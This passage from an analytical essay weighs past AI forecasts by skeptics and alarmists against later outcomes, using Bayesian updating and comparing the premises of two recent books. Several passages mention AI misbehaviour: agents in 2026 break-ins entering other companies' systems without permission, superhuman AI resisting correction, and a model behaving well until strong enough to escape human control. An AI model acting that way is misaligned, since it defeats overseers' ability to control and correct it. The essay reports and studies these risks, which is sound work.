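These mistakes about method made the danger look greater in some ways and smaller in others. A data center that uses as much electricity as a city is much easier for a government to find and regulate than a desktop computer, and a lead of a few months is less frightening than one that appears overnight. But Yudkowsky had hoped that whoever built the first powerful AI would know exactly how it worked, and his mistake about neural networks made him too optimistic about that.

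## How much past errors should change trust in today's arguments

A past error is relevant to a present argument only if the two have something in common, such as a premise, a way of reasoning or the person making them. The old skeptics mostly underestimated what machines would be able to do, but few people still make their arguments in the original form. The old skeptics' record alone therefore doesn't justify discounting today's skeptics by the same amount.

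### Experts and their dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed 95 predictions of when AI would match people. They had expected poor results because people develop good judgment when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the arrival of human-level AI gets that feedback. The experts did contradict one another, with dates spread over so many decades that most of them had to be wrong. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

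Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper became better known for another result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Anyone who still cites the paper to show that AI researchers know no more about timelines than the public is relying on that mistake.

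People who publish a date for human-level AI are also an unusual group. The best-known predictions from before 1980 were too early, but most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s thought it was more than forty years away. The famous skeptics of the 1990s and 2000s may have been just as unrepresentative of their colleagues.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases from both sides, including Dreyfus's criticism of AI, Kurzweil's forecasts and Omohundro's AI drives. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgment, and that all predictions should include more uncertainty. The Kurzweil case also shows the risk of letting people grade their own forecasts. Volunteers judged a little over 40 percent of his forecasts for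 2009 to be true or mostly true, while Kurzweil, using an overlapping list, gave himself 86 percent.

### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

A better test is to collect everyone's forecasts in advance and have someone else score them. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks and tried to persuade each other. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The two groups had done equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

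Both groups underestimated AI. Longterm Wiki reports that, on average, superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred a 9.7 percent probability and experts had given them 24.6 percent. Superforecasters saw a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. The participants expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

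These averages exaggerate the experts' advantage, because they cover only things that happened. Someone who gave every possible advance a probability of 100 percent would have a perfect score. There were also few AI questions, and most of the answers depended on one trend, the rapid improvement of language models.

The tournament also asked about extinction. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing it by 2100, the median expert gave 3 percent, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. One aim, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether people who were accurate in the short term gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The institute found no clear relationship, so track records don't settle the argument. This isn't surprising, since a person can be excellent at predicting test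 scores without having any special insight into whether a very capable machine would escape control.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Claude helped prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress. He had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics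 test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent in September.

Todd and most other forecasters were right, though, to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Nor have experts always underestimated AI abilities. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier set of expert forecasts for milestones such as winning at poker and found six too early and six too late. The underestimates of recent years are good evidence about how forecasters handle very fast progress, but they don't establish a permanent bias that people can simply correct for.

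### Brooks keeps score

Unlike most of the old skeptics, Brooks published dated predictions and graded them every year. On January 1, 2018, he made predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to report on them until 2050. Many have the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well and that, if anything, he had been "a little too optimistic".

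In the middle of the year, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* settled seven more predictions before their dates arrived. He marked six as correct and admitted that he had been too optimistic in predicting that tourists would be flying regularly to the edge of space by 2026. He had said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He had also said that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and he knows of none that can reliably do even one. Nineteen predictions remain, and he expects five of them not to come true in his lifetime.

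This is a good record, especially when many company leaders were promising much more. But a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because it counts as correct if the event never happens, and most heavily promoted technologies arrive late. Brooks also marks some apparent successes as incomplete if they relied on hidden human help, such as advice from Waymo's remote staff when a car can't interpret a situation. This rule could excuse almost any wrong prediction, though he didn't apply it to his prediction about the 50 cities, where he counted Waymo's cars as driverless.

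Brooks predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published the key ideas. Both parts were right, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. He credits his success to knowing how fast research ideas, hype, deployment and economy-wide change each move.

One person has done well at predicting how slowly robots and cars would spread, but did badly when he argued that reasoning needs a body. The difference probably comes from what he was predicting, because a difference in intelligence or expertise can't explain two results from the same person.

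### Two revisions in November 2026

The alarmists' forecasts have moved a great deal, in both directions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they then raised to about 75 percent (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only small changes and reported feeling "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

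METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, describes a similar change by the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

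A large revision isn't a fault in itself. A consistent forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone who gives an event 50 percent sees a 4 percent chance of news that would raise this to 90 percent. If the news doesn't come, they should drop to about 48 percent:

(0.50 − 0.04 × 0.90) ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.48

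A forecast that drops slightly over many quiet months and then makes one big jump can therefore be reasonable. But a model loses credibility when something happens that it gave a very low probability. That acceleration favors a forecast that gave it a 20 percent chance over the model by at least five to one. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. They also kept the same model, selected the runs that matched METR's estimate, and got a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, deserve more weight.

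Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revisions but put the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thought many people were reacting to things they should have noticed months earlier, and worried that some were now overreacting. If both forecasting groups were responding mainly to METR's report, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an error in the report would have misled both.

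### One failed premise, two readers

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a failed premise should shift someone's opinion. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the failure if the conclusion is true ÷ chance of the failure if it is false)

Two hypothetical readers in 2008 are both 80 percent confident (odds of 4 to 1) that AI will not be dangerous before 2050. Both believe that machines can't reason without bodies, and both later learn that this is wrong. That belief was Anna's only reason for her conclusion, but Ben also thinks that people will notice trouble in time and that companies will keep AI away from anything important. The numbers here are illustrative.

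| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before | 80% | 80% |
| Chance the premise fails if the conclusion is true | 10% | 40% |
| Chance the premise fails if the conclusion is false | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence after | 40% | 73% |

Anna can hardly imagine AI staying safe until 2050 unless it needs a body. If her conclusion that AI will stay safe were true, the failure of the premise that it needs a body would be very surprising, so her odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.67 to 1 (4 × 0.10 ÷ 0.60). Ben can easily imagine AI staying safe without needing a body, so his odds fall only to about 2.67 to 1.

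If a second premise then fails, the readers have to ask whether it failed for the same reason as the first. The claims about bodies, evolution and understanding all failed largely because engineers could train networks on human writing. Once Anna knows about language models, she should largely expect the second failure, so she should stay near 40 percent. Treating it as new evidence as strong as the first would wrongly take her down to 10. If Ben's remaining reasons came from people who also assumed that AI would advance slowly, he should check whether those reasons depend on that assumption.

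Anna's new estimate reflects what she believed would follow if AI didn't need a body, and she may have been wrong about that too, so it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous. The catastrophe argument has several steps, and most of the failed premises were objections to the first, that machines will come to exceed human abilities. Suppose she had given that step a 30 percent chance, loss of control a 20 percent chance if it happened, and civilization-scale harm a 50 percent chance if control were lost. Her estimate for catastrophe would be 3 percent. Raising only the first step to 90 percent would bring it to 9 percent. Tripling her estimate is a good reason to take the risk more seriously, but the later steps still need their own evidence.

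The speed of AI progress does affect how experts see the later steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed 67 percent of all catastrophic risk to AI if AI advances rapidly, and about 30 percent if it advances slowly. These figures are shares of the total, so they don't show how large the risk is. But they suggest that someone who no longer expects slow progress should reconsider the later steps as well as when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

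### Are "impossible without" claims worse?

Judging by Brooks's record, claims that one thing is impossible without another may deserve less trust than claims that something is difficult or will happen gradually. The verdicts on the old premises allow a rough test of this.

Six premises have the form "X is impossible without Y." Four failed: that machines can't reason without a body, acquire evolutionarily recent skills without the older ones, become intelligent without about as much computation as evolution used, or be built by people who don't understand intelligence. Two held in a weaker form: that machines can't grasp what words mean without a body, and that nobody can predict an AI's behavior without understanding how it works.

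Of the nine premises about difficulty, cost or pace, one failed: Lanier's claim that searching through complex designs must be slow. Six held in a weaker form: that handling objects is harder than reasoning, that fast-changing layers can't change much, that old code is nearly impossible to clear away, that software can't do complex work reliably, that narrow systems are cheaper and better, and that progress spreads over many builders. It is still open whether machines will pass human level gradually and whether self-improvement will not run away.

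| Kind of claim | Failed | Held in a weaker form | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thing is impossible without another | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Something is harder, costlier or more gradual | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Among the premises with a decided verdict, four of six failed in the first group and one of seven failed in the second. If the kind of claim made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 9 percent of the time. The result also depends on how two of the claims are classified. Lanier described his claims about old code and reliable software as near impossibilities, so someone could reasonably move both to the first group. The failures would then be four of eight and one of five, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 32 percent of the time.

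Even those percentages are too generous, because they were calculated as if the premises were independent, when several came from the same people and failed for the same reason. The people who sort and score the premises also know how things turned out, and a failed prediction is easier to remember than a dull one that came true. The scoring also favors modest claims. A claim that something is "harder" can still count as partly right if it turns out to be only somewhat harder, whereas one counterexample refutes a claim that it is "impossible".

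That last point is a flaw in the test but also part of the reason to believe the lesson. Showing that machines can't reason without bodies requires ruling out every other way of building them, including ways nobody has thought of, while showing that robot hands are harder to build than chess programs only requires comparing the two. Some "impossible without" claims are true, such as that a computer can't run without energy, but in that case physicists can explain why no alternative could exist. The skeptics usually knew only that nobody had found one. So it makes sense to ask anyone making such a claim today what rules out the alternatives, and to be doubtful if the answer is only that every known method fails.

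### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made one of the best-known recent cases against the catastrophe argument in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI over decades and can stay in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

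| Main premise | Closest earlier premise | How the earlier one did |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take decades to change the economy | Change will be gradual (Brooks) | Still open, though true so far |
| People with good tools can keep up with AI at the tasks that bring power | People will stay ahead by merging with machines (Brooks) | Failed |
| Ordinary safeguards can control AI even if its aims are flawed | Engineers will add safeguards, as they do to table saws (Pinker) | Undecided, but it relied on slow progress |
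| Companies won't give important powers to AI that hasn't proved reliable | Unreliable machines stay harmless (Lanier) | Failed |

The premise about the economy is the best supported. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took about forty years. Forecasters who expected little effect on output and jobs by 2026 were right, and so was Brooks about taxis. However, an intelligence explosion would need only AI companies to adopt AI, not hospitals and banks, and AI companies have adopted it very quickly.

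Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that mathematics was never one of the tasks that bring power. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can predict elections. Their prediction is more careful than Brooks's promise, and researchers can test it. But it resembles a premise that failed, which is a reason to test it soon and to include other sources of power, such as breaking into computers and designing weapons.

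They would probably say that the break-ins of 2026 support their view of safeguards, because the damage was limited, people found the causes, and better isolation of test systems would have prevented much of it, as with any immature technology. That is a fair reading of the cases so far. But nobody had given those agents permission to enter another company's systems. A company's caution about granting powers to AI offers little protection if the AI can get them without permission.

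### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone. They give no date. The book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, uses the superforecasters' 2.3 percent estimate to argue that big advances can arrive without warning, and claims no special knowledge of when the next will come. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the basement project Yudkowsky once expected, and his mistake about that project is no reason to reject the argument.

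| Main premise | Closest earlier premise | How the earlier one did |
|---|---|---|
| Developers grow AI by training and don't understand the result | Builders must understand intelligence first (Allen and Greaves, Yudkowsky) | Failed, which supports the book |
| Training won't reliably produce the aims that developers want | Evolution shows what engineers can expect (Baum, Lanier) | Mostly failed |
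| Superhuman AI will have reasons to take resources and resist correction | Most goals give a machine such reasons (Omohundro) | Held in a weaker form |
| People would lose a conflict with it | None close enough to compare | Untested |
| Nobody can make it safe without a far better science of AI, because there is no second try | Nobody can predict an AI's behavior without understanding it (Yudkowsky) | Held in a weaker form |

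The premise about aims draws on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection rewarded people only for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Earlier comparisons with evolution did badly because engineers had options that evolution lacked, and they have some here too, such as reading a model's reasoning and retraining it. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that they use evolution only to show that a training process can produce aims nobody intended, whereas Baum was trying to calculate the resources required. One example is enough to show that this can happen, but not that it nearly always will, and their book needs the stronger claim.

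The premise about a second try is an "impossible without" claim, so the lesson from the old debate applies to alarmists too. AI researchers made enormous progress without understanding what they built, and they might make it safe the same way, by trying things and keeping what works. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer, which is that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Developers lost some money when a language model failed and could try again, but they might not get another chance after failing to control a superhuman machine. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

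How much past errors should change trust in today's arguments depends on how different a dangerous AI would be from the systems before it. If AI improves in small steps, developers can learn from the failures of slightly weaker systems, as they did in 2026. But those lessons may not carry over if a model behaves well only until it is strong enough to overcome human control. Testing more old predictions won't show which case is right. Researchers could help settle this by giving a series of increasingly capable models hidden chances to escape supervision and checking whether safeguards developed on each model still work on the next.

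Doubts about the premises of either Yudkowsky and Soares's book or Narayanan and Kapoor's argument don't make the other pair right. If a reader gives each of the book's five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). That is far from the certainty in the book's title, but it is a much higher risk than most people would accept when boarding a plane.
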